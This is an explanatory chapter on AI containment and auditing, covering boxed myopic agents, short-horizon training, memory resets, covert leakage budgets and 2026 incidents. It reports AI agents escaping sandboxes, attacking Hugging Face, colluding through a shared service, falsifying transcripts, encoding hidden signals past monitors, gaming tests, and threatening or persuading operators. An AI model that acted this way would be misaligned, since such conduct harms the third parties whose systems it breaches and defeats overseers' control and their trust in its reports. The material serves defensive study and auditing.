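| Software-based | A program that compares the arm's position with a stored limit | If the learner can't alter the program, the stored limit or the position readings |

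A weak motor limits how hard an arm can push from rest, but a moving arm can hit much harder. A 10-kilogram arm moving at 1 metre per second has 5 joules of kinetic energy. If it stops within a centimetre, it exerts an average force of 500 newtons, even if its motor can push with only 50 newtons. An engineer who relies on a weak motor therefore also needs a speed limit, which is often a program that reads a sensor and stops the arm.

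Robots that share a workspace with people use three main methods to protect them, according to the consultancy IBF Solutions. A person can guide the arm by hand, the robot can keep its distance from people, or the system can limit the robot's power and force. The second method is another reachable-set calculation, with the person's movements included. If a person walks at 1.6 metres per second and the robot takes half a second to detect them and stop, they can cover 0.8 metres in that time. The robot therefore has to begin stopping when the person is at least 0.8 metres away, plus the distance the robot itself travels. This method depends on the detector and the program that reads it.

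The 2025 edition requires more than 20 safety functions, up from only a few in the 2011 edition, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. Functions that rely on software or sensors add to the trusted base. The new edition also introduces Class I for very weak robots, with a test of the maximum force they exert. IBF Solutions says these robots' controls usually have to meet only performance level b, the second lowest of five reliability grades. That may be reasonable for faults that occur by chance, but a learner that can influence a safety function could cause it to fail far more often.

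ISO no longer uses the term "collaborative robot", because whether people can safely work beside a robot depends on the whole application. A gentle arm becomes dangerous when it holds a welding torch. In an ordinary factory, the engineer chooses the tool and can assess its risks beforehand. If a learner can choose what the arm picks up, the engineer has to assess every object the arm can reach, or keep dangerous objects away from it.

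## Episodes and memory resets

A timed restart limits how long any policy can drive a machine. Dividing a learner's work into episodes can impose a similar limit, since a door that stays shut until the episode ends restricts every policy until then. Researchers also use episodes to remove the learner's incentive to cause trouble later. A learner has an incentive to do something if doing it would raise the reward it maximises. Removing an incentive changes the behaviour of a policy that pursues reward but does not limit a policy that pursues something else.

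Cohen and colleagues designed the closed room for an algorithm they call Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, which uses episodes in both ways. "Myopic" means that the algorithm looks no further ahead than the current episode.

### The algorithm

An episode has $m$ steps. In each step, one message appears on the screen and the operator enters a reply and a reward. The operator can end the episode early by pressing the button that opens the door. Before the door opens, the computer fills in the remaining steps with blank replies and rewards of 0. If he presses the button after step 12 of 20, for example, the last eight steps have rewards of 0. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it, and the door then locks again. A time limit ensures that every episode ends.

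The learner has a collection of world-models, each of which predicts the replies and rewards that would follow any sequence of messages. Every model starts with a prior weight, which is its probability before any evidence, and the learner updates these weights after each reply. At the start of episode $i$ it takes the most probable model, $\hat{\nu}^{(i)}$, and follows a policy that satisfies

$$\pi_i^* \in \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\hat{\nu}^{(i)}}\left[\sum_{j=0}^{m-1} r_{(i,j)}\right]$$

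where $r_{(i,j)}$ is the reward at step $j$ of episode $i$. The policy therefore maximises the total reward that the model predicts for this episode, and rewards from later episodes don't appear in the sum.

In some episodes a human mentor chooses the messages instead, so that the learner can find out what works. The chance of this is proportional to how much the learner expects to learn from it, up to a maximum of 1. Cohen and colleagues prove that the mentor's share of the episodes shrinks towards zero and that the learner eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. (The mentor has to be behind the same doors as the operator, because a request for help from someone outside would itself be a channel.)

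These proofs assume that the true world is one of the models in the collection. The collection therefore has to be so large that no real computer could run the algorithm. Cohen and colleagues offer it as a precise object to reason about, and hope that practical systems can later copy the features that make it safe.

### Why influence outside the room earns nothing

Cohen and colleagues draw the setup as a graph with arrows from causes to effects. During an episode, a message affects the operator, who decides the reward. The message can affect the outside world only through the operator, after the door opens. The outside world can then affect the room in later episodes, and therefore later rewards. But no chain of arrows runs from a message, through the outside world, to a reward in the same episode.

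Suppose the learner could persuade the operator to install a program elsewhere that would take over the reward system and give maximum reward forever. A learner that maximises its lifetime reward has a strong incentive to do this. Boxed Myopic AI has no such incentive, because every reward in the current episode is final before the operator can install anything. Persuading the operator would even reduce its reward if it took up steps that could have earned some. Cohen and colleagues call a system with no incentive to gain power outside the room "unambitious".

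The graph describes the real world, but the learner plans with a model it has learned. If that model is wrong about what determines the reward, the learner may act as though influencing the outside world would increase its reward.

Cohen and colleagues warn about one such error. The computer stores the rewards in a memory chip, and someone could change the chip's contents after the door opens. In one world-model, the reward is whatever the operator types, while in another it is whatever number the chip ends up holding. As long as nobody has tampered with the chip, the two models make the same predictions about everything that has happened, so ordinary experience can't show which is correct. Under the second model, tricking the operator into starting a process that later alters the chip would raise the current episode's reward. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a reassuring causal graph doesn't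 by itself show that the agent will behave well.

### Penalising models that track the outside world

To fix this, they make the second kind of model less probable from the start. Each world-model is a Turing machine that works in two phases. During an episode, it reads the learner's messages and outputs replies and rewards, but it can use only $\ell$ cells of working memory. Between episodes, it has unlimited memory but can't output anything. Each cell of the limited memory multiplies the model's prior weight by $\beta$, a number between 0 and 1. With $\beta = 1/10$, a model that needs three more cells than another starts with a thousandth of the other's weight, other things being equal.

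A model in which the operator's typing settles the reward can treat the outside world as frozen during the episode and catch up afterwards, when memory is free. A model in which later tampering settles the reward has to work out what will happen outside before it can output the reward, so it has to fit those events into the limited memory as well. (The 2021 version of the algorithm also charges for the machine's internal states, which could otherwise serve as extra memory.)

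Lemma 1 of the original paper shows that the penalty does its job. If $\mu$ is a perfectly accurate model,

$$\lim_{\beta \to 0} \; \inf_{\pi} \; \Pr{}^{\pi}_{\mu}\Big[\exists i_0 \;\forall i > i_0: \text{Space}(\hat{\nu}^{(i)}) \le \text{Space}(\mu)\Big] = 1$$

where $\text{Space}$ is the limited memory a model uses and $\inf_\pi$ picks out the policy for which the probability is lowest. In words, with a severe enough penalty, it is almost certain that from some episode $i_0$ onwards the favoured model never needs more space than the accurate one.

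The proof relies on the fact that a wrong model rarely predicts better than the true model, $\mu$, by luck. Suppose all the models that need more space than $\mu$ start with a combined weight less than a thousandth of $\mu$'s. For one of them to end up with more weight than $\mu$, the group has to assign the observations over 1,000 times the probability that $\mu$ does. The probability that this keeps happening forever is at most one in 1,000. Lowering $\beta$ shrinks the group's starting weight and therefore this probability.

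The lemma rules out models that need too much space, but the harmful ones might need very little, so Cohen and colleagues have to add an assumption. They call a model **benign** if the reward it predicts matches some real quantity that doesn't depend on outside events caused by the episode's messages. Under their Space Requirements Assumption, any non-benign model that is accurate enough about what happens under the learner's own policy needs more space than $\mu$.

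Theorem 5 then follows in three steps:

1. From some episode onwards, the favoured model is accurate about what happens under the learner's policy. This is a known result about Bayesian prediction.
2. From some episode onwards, with high probability, the favoured model needs no more space than $\mu$, by Lemma 1.
3. An accurate model that isn't benign would need more space than $\mu$, by assumption. So once both conditions hold, the favoured model is benign.

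As $\beta$ approaches 0, the probability that the favoured model eventually becomes benign and stays benign approaches 1.

The theorem gives no value for $i_0$, so the dangerous period could last ten episodes or ten billion. A severe penalty probably lengthens this period. With $\beta = 1/1{,}024$, an accurate model that uses a million more cells than a crude one needs ten million bits of evidence to overcome its initial disadvantage.

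The evidence for the Space Requirements Assumption is thin. For each of ten simulated control tasks, Cohen and colleagues found the smallest neural network that scored above the median. Larger tasks generally needed wider networks, from 8 units for a task with three variables to 1,600 for one with 24. But another task with 24 variables needed only 400, so the width also depends on how hard the task is. The assumption concerns a world and a room inside it. Cohen and colleagues don't claim to have settled the matter, and they say a better test would compare a task with a larger task that contains it.

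### What holds for which policies

The argument combines claims of very different strength:

| Claim | Which policies it covers | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond a small, fixed number of bits leaves before the door opens | Every policy | The room, and the verified operating system on the computer |
| Steps after the button earn 0 | Every policy | The software that records rewards |
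| The favoured model eventually needs no more space than the true one (Lemma 1) | Every policy for choosing messages, if the learner updates its models in the prescribed way | The true world being among the models, and a small enough $\beta$ |
| The favoured model is eventually benign (Theorem 5) | Boxed Myopic AI's own policy | The same, and the Space Requirements Assumption |
| Outside influence is not worth seeking | A policy that maximises current-episode reward under a benign model | Theorem 5 |

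Only the first two rows give guarantees about the boundary that hold for every policy. Lemma 1 also holds for every policy, but it limits which model the learner ends up with, not what leaves the room. The last two rows apply only eventually, and only with high probability.

Even a perfectly unambitious system is indifferent to what happens to people in the outside world, so it may recommend a harmful medicine if the operator would find that answer most convincing. Cohen and colleagues accept that the system will aim for convincing answers, which are correct only to the extent that the operator can tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

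They don't regard such deception as a dangerous failure, because people can keep adjusting the system until it works. For example, after discovering that an earlier solution was wrong, the operators could use a new episode to ask for the best argument against the next proposal. In another variant, two learners in the same room argue opposite sides of a question, and both lose if the door opens before the debate ends. This reasoning works for mistakes that people can discover and survive, but it is weaker for an answer whose first use does irreversible damage. The algorithm doesn't prevent a learner from showing the operators such an answer.

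Cohen and colleagues consider blackmail a more serious concern. The learner could threaten damage outside the room unless the operator gives it high rewards, and it would have no incentive to call off the threat afterwards. They reply that the threat can work only through the operator, so he can defeat it by doing nothing in the outside world once he leaves. They add that an existential catastrophe probably isn't the most credible threat the learner could make. The first reply seems sound for an open threat if the operator also discards everything else he learned in that session, but it doesn't help with a plan that he carries out without recognising it.

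They acknowledge that they can make only informal claims about the early episodes. They hope the learner will discover very quickly that opening the door ends the supply of reward, especially if the mentor demonstrates it. Elaborate plans for the outside world require an accurate picture of it, which should take much longer to form because the learner never observes that world directly. This order seems plausible for a learner that starts with no knowledge. A language model has already been trained on a large part of the internet before its first episode, so it would have the picture of the outside world first.

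### Short horizons in practice

Boxed Myopic AI pursues reward by definition. Developers of real systems only use reward to adjust a network, and they hope the resulting policy reflects it. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested how a short horizon affects such training. They had no sealed room, so they shortened the horizon from an episode to a single step. The reward for a step is its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. The overseer makes this judgement without seeing what happens next.

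In a causal graph of this set-up, the learner provably has a control incentive over the current state, reward and approval, but not over any later state or reward. Ordinary training creates an incentive over later states and rewards as well. The learner can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step.

Their three experiments each offered a way of cheating that takes more than one step:

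| Task | The cheat | Ordinary training | One-step training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Write tests so simple that bad code passes | Cheated, with higher measured scores and worse code | Lower measured scores and better code |
| Rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the rewritten text | Hide the nationality in the wording | Cheated without alerting the monitor | Scored about as well as is possible without the nationality |
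| Push one block into a hole on a grid, watched by a camera | Block the camera with one block and score with both | Cheated | Pushed in one block |

The first two experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, and the third used a simple planning algorithm. In the loan task, the researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model described the same finances more sceptically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and its second step used this difference in tone to decide. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, the model's performance fell sharply. The swap did not affect the model with one-step training.

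The rewritten application was therefore a covert channel between the two steps, and a monitor that read every word did not close it. One-step training removed the incentive to use the channel but left it open, so a policy could still use it for other reasons. Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't guarantee that a policy won't carry out a multi-step cheat, only that the training doesn't encourage one.

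The incentive also came back easily in one version of the loan task, where the overseer judged each rewritten application by having a frozen copy of the model make a decision from it and checking the result. The model soon learned to hide the nationality in the tone again, because the frozen copy responded to that signal. To keep the incentive out, the overseer must approve each step based on whether it looks sensible in advance, not on how it turns out.

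A drawback of Farquhar and colleagues' method is that an overseer can't approve a brilliant move that nobody understands, such as AlphaGo's 37th move in its second Go game against Lee Sedol. They intend the method for later systems whose plans people can no longer follow. They don't recommend it for present systems, because they expect developers to detect and correct any cheating by those systems.

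### Selection between episodes

Developers can also bring the incentive back without changing the reward function. Suppose a policy gives up 0.1 of its reward in each episode to influence the operator, and this raises its reward in the next episode by 0.3. Training that looks at one episode at a time will discourage the habit, because it only lowers reward within each episode. But if the developers train many versions and keep the one with the highest total over ten episodes, they will favor a version with the habit, because it loses 1.0 in total and gains 2.7.

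*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) reports this effect in small experiments. In one, a learner repeatedly plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Defecting always earns more reward in the current round, but cooperating raises the reward available in the next. The learner was meant to maximize only the current round's reward, so it should always have defected. Simple training methods worked as intended. But with the same reward, learners sometimes began to cooperate when the researchers added population-based training, which regularly replaces the worst fifth of a group of learners with copies of the best fifth. Learners trained with Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning method, sometimes cooperated even without population-based training.

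The same could happen with a commercial system if the company computes each training update from one conversation but releases whichever version had the best ratings over a month. An engineer who relies on short episodes therefore has to examine how people choose between versions as well as how they train each one.

Krueger and colleagues propose a partial remedy called context swapping, which rotates learners through separate copies of the environment so that each learner leaves a copy before it can benefit from the changes it made there. This worked in their simplest tests but not in a simulation of a news recommender. It also requires that the copies don't influence each other. Closed rooms meet this condition only while their doors are shut, because the operators all return to the same outside world.

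All these methods remove an incentive for a behaviour but don't prohibit it, so the behaviour may still occur for other reasons.

### A policy with other aims

Training might produce a policy that pursues a goal outside the room, perhaps because pursuing it went along with high reward during training. The incentive argument provides no protection against such a policy, which would follow its plan even though the plan earns nothing this episode. Only the boundary still limits it. Until the door opens, this policy can affect the outside world no more than any other, and afterwards its influence is limited to what the operator read and whatever small amount leaked through the walls.

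Training exerts some pressure against such a policy. If the policy uses steps to persuade the operator to do something outside, it gets less reward than one that uses them on the task, and further training will tend to weaken the habit. But many choices don't affect the reward. Suppose ten of the 1,024 alloys on the laboratory's list are equally good. A policy can choose among those ten for its own purposes and still get full reward. This gives it $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits, of influence per answer that no reward signal will discourage. A policy could also do its job faithfully until it sees a particular date or phrase, and then do damage before training can respond.

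People disagree about whether training mostly produces policies that pursue reward. Those who think it does will find the incentive argument a substantial source of safety, while those who doubt it will value only the containment barrier.

### What a reset has to erase

Boxed Myopic AI doesn't forget anything between episodes. Its models draw on the complete record of every earlier conversation, and only the reward starts afresh. A **reset** is a different measure, which returns the system, or a stated part of it, to a known earlier state. For an engineer, a claim such as "we reset the system after every session" is incomplete until it lists what goes back and what stays:

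| What may persist | What it could carry into the next episode | What clearing it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory, including the text of the conversation | The policy's plans and observations so far | Very little |
| Weights | Anything that training has put into them | All learning since the saved copy |
| Notes and files | A message from one episode to the next | The convenience of an assistant that remembers |
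| Stored conversations awaiting training | Text that later changes the weights | The training data |
| Logs | The same, if the learner or its training ever reads them | The evidence an auditor needs |
| The operator's memory | A phrase that he repeats next time | A new operator for every episode |
| The outside world | Anything people did because of an earlier answer | No reset can clear it |

Wiping the working memory is easy, and many products do so when a user opens a new conversation, but this leaves all other stored state in place. Deleting the logs would destroy the evidence of what happened, so the engineer can instead keep them where the learner can't read them and make sure that nobody trains on them.

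A full reset of the learner is a form of noninterference between episodes, because the machine begins each episode in exactly the same state whatever the policy did in the last one. A learner that improves from one episode to the next can't satisfy this, because its improvement is an effect of earlier episodes. Developers who want both noninterference and improvement can restore the same frozen weights after every episode and replace them only at scheduled updates, in which case the guarantee covers the episodes between two updates. They could also let a small, fixed amount of information through. If training may only choose one of 1,024 settings after each episode, at most ten bits pass from each episode to the next inside the machine, whereas an unrestricted update to a large model's weights could carry billions.

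Even a perfect reset doesn't make a dangerous policy safe, because the saved copy it restores contains the policy and any plans its weights already encode. The reset only prevents the policy from building on what it saw or did in earlier episodes, unless somebody tells it what happened in them.

### Adding up episodes and copies

People outside remember earlier answers even if the learner doesn't. If each episode lets out at most $n$ bits, then $N$ episodes can let out $N \times n$ bits, and $K$ copies of the learner running in parallel can let out

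$$K \times N \times n \text{ bits}.$$

At ten bits per episode, 1,000 copies running 100 episodes each convey a total of a million bits, or 125,000 characters of plain text. The closed room's unintended channels add up in the same way. If the time the door opens conveys 12 bits per session, 1,000 sessions convey 12,000 bits even if the screen stays blank.

Wiping the learner's memory slows this accumulation but may not stop it. Suppose a policy leaks a 256-bit key through ten-bit answers, one per episode. If its memory persists between episodes, it needs 26 episodes. If a reset wipes its memory after each one, it can divide the key into 64 four-bit pieces and send one per episode, using the other six bits to identify the piece. It has no record of which pieces it has already sent, so it picks one at random each time. Sending all 64 pieces then takes about 304 episodes on average, roughly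 twelve times as many as without the reset.

A much stronger limit holds if the learner is also deterministic. Suppose the operator asks one question per episode from a fixed list of 50, and the weights, the clock and everything else the learner can observe are the same every time. The learner then always gives the same answer to the same question. Its answers form a table with 50 rows of ten bits each, so no policy can send more than 500 bits, however many episodes there are. Running more copies doesn't raise the limit, because they all produce the same table. The limit would no longer hold if the learner had a source of random numbers, could see the date or received even one training update.

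In the alloy example, the menu bound limited the chance of a serious accident to about one in 1,000 per answer. This risk also accumulates. Over 100 answers, the chance of at least one accident is at most about 10%, if each answer can do harm only by itself and the one-in-a-million baseline holds whatever happened before. If a reader can combine the answers into one long message, the menu bound no longer guarantees anything. Sending the answers to separate laboratories helps only as long as the laboratories don't compare them.

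The engineer has to limit the total number of bits the system can send out over its lifetime, with one limit shared among all copies that have access to the same secrets or the same readers. To enforce this, the boundary has to count the bits sent and block all further output once the total reaches the limit. The count has to be kept in storage that the learner can't write to, and it has to survive every reset, because a reset that cleared it would give the policy a fresh allowance.

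## Auditing a containment claim

After an engineer builds a boundary, an auditor usually has to decide whether to trust it. The auditor typically receives a claim like "our agents run in isolated sandboxes with no internet access" rather than a formula with its assumptions listed. OpenAI and Anthropic both relied on claims like this in 2026, and both found that theirs had been false for weeks or months.

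### Six questions

An auditor can take any such claim through the same questions, in this order:

1. What does the builder promise?
2. For which policies does the promise hold?
3. Which parts has somebody proved?
4. Which parts has somebody measured?
5. Which parts does the builder assume?
6. Who would notice if the promise failed?

In the sandbox claim, "no internet access" might mean only that the sandbox has no direct connection, or it might mean that nothing an agent does can move data to or from the internet. The second claim is false if an agent can get another machine to fetch a file from the internet, even when the sandbox has no direct connection.

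If the only evidence is that no agent got out during testing, the promise covers the policies that ran during testing and no others.

The auditor can go through the boundary part by part and separate what is proved, what is measured and what is assumed. The report of a proof should include the exact program version and settings it covers. The report of a measurement should include what the sender was doing, because a test with one signal doesn't give the maximum over all signals. Anything neither proved nor measured is an assumption, even if nobody has written it down.

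A failed boundary often looks just like a working one, so the auditor needs to know who would see the first sign of failure, how soon, and whether that person has the authority to stop the run.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), each agent had its own sandbox, which was supposed to keep it off the internet. The sandboxes shared one service that could go online to fetch software packages for them.

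The boundary depended on the assumption that agents could use the package service only to install packages. They also used it to leave one another messages and, by exploiting its flaws, to reach the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, one agent first tried to connect directly, was stopped by the outbound network controls, and then got out through the package service. In that case, the claim that agents could not connect directly held, but the broader claim that they could not reach the internet failed.

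In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents supposedly isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI's technical report also lists the signs that people saw:

| Date | Sign of trouble | Response |
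|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July alert did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, and responders traced it to the evaluation | Staff on call advised that the run didn't have to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that the package service had been taken over | OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed the evaluations on 7 July |
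| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a security incident | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI stopped the evaluations and connected them to the Hugging Face incident on 20 July |

The monitoring tools raised alarms, but OpenAI took about eight weeks from the first sign to understand what its agents had done. By then, the victim had already gone public.

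Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and received over a thousand transcripts. Their review concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not cover OpenAI's investigation or its planned fixes, so the table relies on OpenAI's account. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, but the reviewers state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

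They also found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The changes were small and, in the cases they saw, meant to fool an automated scorer rather than human investigators. Still, an auditor who relies on transcripts has to count their integrity as an assumption.

### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude had to break into fictional targets and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic intended the exercises to run without internet access and told Claude in the instructions that there was none. But the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular.

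Claude therefore didn't need to get past a barrier. In six runs it went online and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations, the earliest of them in April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and identified all three incidents by the next day. Until then, neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known about the open connection. The two victims Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed anything either. METR's independent review was still under discussion at that point, so this account is Anthropic's own.

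Six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed were bad, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of the six. Checking the connection would have been much easier. A short program in the sandbox that tried to contact an outside address would have exposed an open connection like this one, whatever policy ran there later. A failed attempt would have shown only that one route was closed. Anthropic lists careful validation of all internet paths among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

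The three models involved behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real, and the newest one stopped its attack. Anthropic finds this cautiously encouraging but notes that the three incidents weren't a controlled comparison. An auditor can't count the model's stopping as evidence that the boundary holds, because the class $\Pi$ also contains policies that would continue the attack.

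### The training run in September

On 20 September, a model in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter and reached the live internet. OpenAI had wrongly assumed that the filter's settings were correct. According to OpenAI's account, relayed in Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later.

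Eighteen minutes is much better than eight weeks, but a monitor of this kind detects a breach only after it has begun. In 18 minutes, 108 megabytes can leave even under an egress limit of 100 kilobytes a second, and that could include every password on the machine.

OpenAI also replayed the July activity through its new monitoring. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, although the system's designers already knew about the incident. The replay also doesn't show how people would have responded to the alert, and in July the response was a large part of the problem.

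Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that OpenAI halted training of its most capable models after the September breach and resumed on 1 October with internet access barred. Singh dates the breach to 2 September, which is probably a misprint. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents.

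METR has since tested OpenAI's internal monitoring system. According to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*, METR estimated that only 75% to 94% of the internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring. It also found settings that could switch monitoring off for new agents. OpenAI says it has patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR hasn't evaluated that claim. If OpenAI had answered the sixth question with "our monitoring system", that answer would have left out an estimated 6% to 25% of this traffic.

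### Configured boundaries and proved ones

As OpenAI and Anthropic describe all three boundaries, people had set up containers, network rules and shared services and believed, without proof, that the combination would keep the models in. The breaches show that this belief was false. They don't refute any theorem about containment, because a breach can at most show that one of a correct theorem's assumptions was false for a particular system.

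A proof would not necessarily have prevented the breaches. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to escape a container. A verified kernel such as seL4 might well have blocked that step. But the agents had already reached the internet through the package service, which they had permission to use, so the kernel's proof could have remained valid throughout the attack on Hugging Face. In Moon and Varshney's terms, effect exclusivity was false. OpenAI had to deal with the service itself, and eventually removed it from that environment.

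In Anthropic's case, a perfectly verified sandbox still satisfies its specification after somebody connects it to the internet, unless the specification covers that connection.

A claim can also become false after the audit. OpenAI warns in its technical report that establishing security guarantees once is not enough, because several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks can combine to create a security gap. The auditor should ask which changes trigger a new check and who is responsible for it.

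### Combining doubts

Suppose a proof is correct but relies on $k$ assumptions, and the auditor gives assumption $i$ a probability $p_i$ of being false. Then

$$\Pr[\text{at least one assumption is false}] \;\le\; p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_k.$$

The chance that at least one of a guarantee's assumptions is false is at most the sum of each assumption's chance of being false. This is called the union bound. It holds because the sum includes every case in which an assumption is false, and counts a case more than once if several assumptions are false in it. With five assumptions, each 1% likely to be false, the guarantee has at most a 5% chance of lapsing.

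The auditor can use the sum as an upper bound without knowing how the five assumptions are related. The chance that at least one is false is 1% if they are always true or false together, about 4.9% if they are independent, and 5% if no two can be false at once. If the theorem itself permits a breach with probability $\varepsilon$, the auditor adds $\varepsilon$ to the sum.

The bound also gives a numerical reason to keep the trusted base small. Fifty assumptions at 1% each already add up to 50%. The bound covers only the listed assumptions, so the auditor should add an entry for the possibility that the list is incomplete. In OpenAI's and Anthropic's cases, the number for that entry should have been large.

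The benefit of a second barrier depends on its independence from the first. If two independent barriers each fail with probability 1%, the probability that both fail is one in 10,000. If a shared component causes all their failures, that probability is 1%, and the second barrier adds nothing. OpenAI's technical report now recommends several overlapping and independent controls for each security objective. In July, the agents' isolation from one another and from the internet depended on the same package service.

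### A learner that looks for the false assumption

Engineers often take the 1% figures from records of how similar equipment has performed. Those records show how often a fault caused trouble in ordinary use, but the union bound requires the probability that the fault exists.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a network filter has a gap, and that ordinary traffic would hit such a gap about once in 20 years. Trouble will then appear in the records for about 1% of filter-years (20% of 5%). An ordinary office can use the 1% annual figure, because a gap does no harm unless traffic hits it. A learner that tries thousands of unusual requests might find the gap in an afternoon, so the auditor has to use 20%. If containment depends on five assumptions as uncertain as the filter having no gap, the union bound on the chance of failure rises from 5% to 100%, which provides no guarantee. Even if the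 five are independent, the chance that at least one is false is 67%.

The July breach suggests why learners might search harder for gaps than ordinary users do. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried increasingly risky approaches as they spent more effort. A learner may therefore start searching for gaps simply because someone gave it an impossible task.

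Agents can also share what they find, so a gap that only one in 1,000 would discover may soon be available to all of them. Training can also make agents search for gaps more often. OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings increasingly often during a training run that contributed to the model behind the attack, and that training then reinforced this behaviour. A fault rate measured early in training could therefore be much lower than the rate at the end.

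OpenAI reports that its production instructions and software can cut a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in this evaluation more than a hundredfold. That reduction is worthwhile, but it doesn't show that the boundary would hold against an attack. If 700 agents would otherwise join an attack, a hundredfold reduction leaves seven, and a single agent may be enough to breach the boundary.

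### A full audit

Suppose a company wants assurance that a learner can't send out its own weights, which fill $10^{12}$ bytes. The learner communicates only by text. An engineer claims that it can emit at most 2,000 bytes per episode over at most 200 episodes, so its total output is at most 400,000 bytes.

The containment claim limits the number of bytes that leave through the screen over the learner's lifetime. The limit applies to all copies together, because output accumulates over copies as well as episodes. The claim does not cover the meaning of the text.

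The limit is supposed to hold for every policy, including one that changes during an episode. The auditor therefore rejects any evidence about how the learner has behaved and examines only the boundary.

**The proof.** The output program keeps three numbers: the current episode $e$, the bytes $b$ sent in that episode, and the total $t$. They start at 1, 0 and 0. The engineer proves that these conditions always hold:

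$$e \le 200, \qquad b \le 2{,}000, \qquad t \le 2{,}000\,(e-1) + b.$$

The program sends a byte only if $b$ is below 2,000, and then adds 1 to both $b$ and $t$, so all three conditions still hold. It starts a new episode only if $e$ is below 200, and then adds 1 to $e$ and sets $b$ to 0. This increases the right-hand side of the last condition by 2,000 minus the old value of $b$, which is never negative, so the condition still holds. Therefore $t$ can never exceed $2{,}000 \times 199 + 2{,}000 = 400{,}000$.

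The learner can also convey information by choosing the length of each message. This adds only about one bit over 200 episodes, because nearly all possible messages of up to 2,000 bytes are exactly 2,000 bytes long. The boundary releases each message at a fixed time, so timing adds nothing if the schedule is exact.

The proof doesn't cover heat, radio signals or small variations in the release time. Suppose the engineer's measurements support a combined limit of one byte a second for these unintended channels, and each episode lasts an hour. The channels could then carry up to 3,600 bytes per episode, more than the screen can. Over 200 episodes they add 720,000 bytes, which raises the total to 1.12 million.

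**The assumptions.** The auditor finds five, and asks whether a policy could exploit each one or make it false:

| Assumption | What a policy could do |
|---|---|
| There are no routes out besides the screen and the measured channels | Look for a route that the engineer missed |
| The learner can't alter the three numbers | Look for a fault in the hardware that protects them |
| Nobody resets the count or gives another copy its own allowance | Give such useful answers that the company wants more than 200 episodes |
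| Nobody carries the weights out by hand | Persuade an operator to copy them |
| The recipient doesn't already have a closely related model | Nothing, but the developers may have made this false before training began |

The last assumption is easy to miss. If the developers started from a public model and trained only a small add-on, a thief needs to steal only the add-on. An add-on of 200,000 numbers at two bytes each is 400,000 bytes, which is exactly the allowance.

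A separate device on the screen's cable can count the bytes, cut the connection at 400,000, and alert a named person. This would expose a fault in the output program but not an unlisted route, because nothing that leaves by such a route passes through the device.

If the assumptions hold, the audit rules out weight theft. The screen's 400,000 bytes are 4 parts in 10 million of the weight file, and adding the measured channels brings the total to about 1 part in a million. Even if a thief could compress the weights a hundredfold, the screen could carry only 4 parts in 100,000 of the compressed file. A tenfold error in the measurements would not change the conclusion.

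The audit settles almost nothing about the text. The allowance is about the length of a novel, enough for 12,500 encryption keys of 256 bits each. A single episode's 2,000 bytes could hold a page of bad medical advice or a short program that the operator shouldn't run. The menu bound is useless at this length. The learner could also undermine the audit's assumptions by using its permitted output to persuade someone to reset the count or copy the weights. After a careful inspection, the auditor could reasonably accept 1% for the hardware assumption, but should be much more doubtful about the two assumptions that depend on people who read what the learner writes.

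### Safety cases

An audit like this one can form part of a **safety case**. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. The main claim, such as "this training run is acceptably safe", rests on narrower claims, each of which needs its own evidence. The limit of 400,000 bytes could support a claim about weight theft, but claims about misleading text and dangerous programs would need other evidence.

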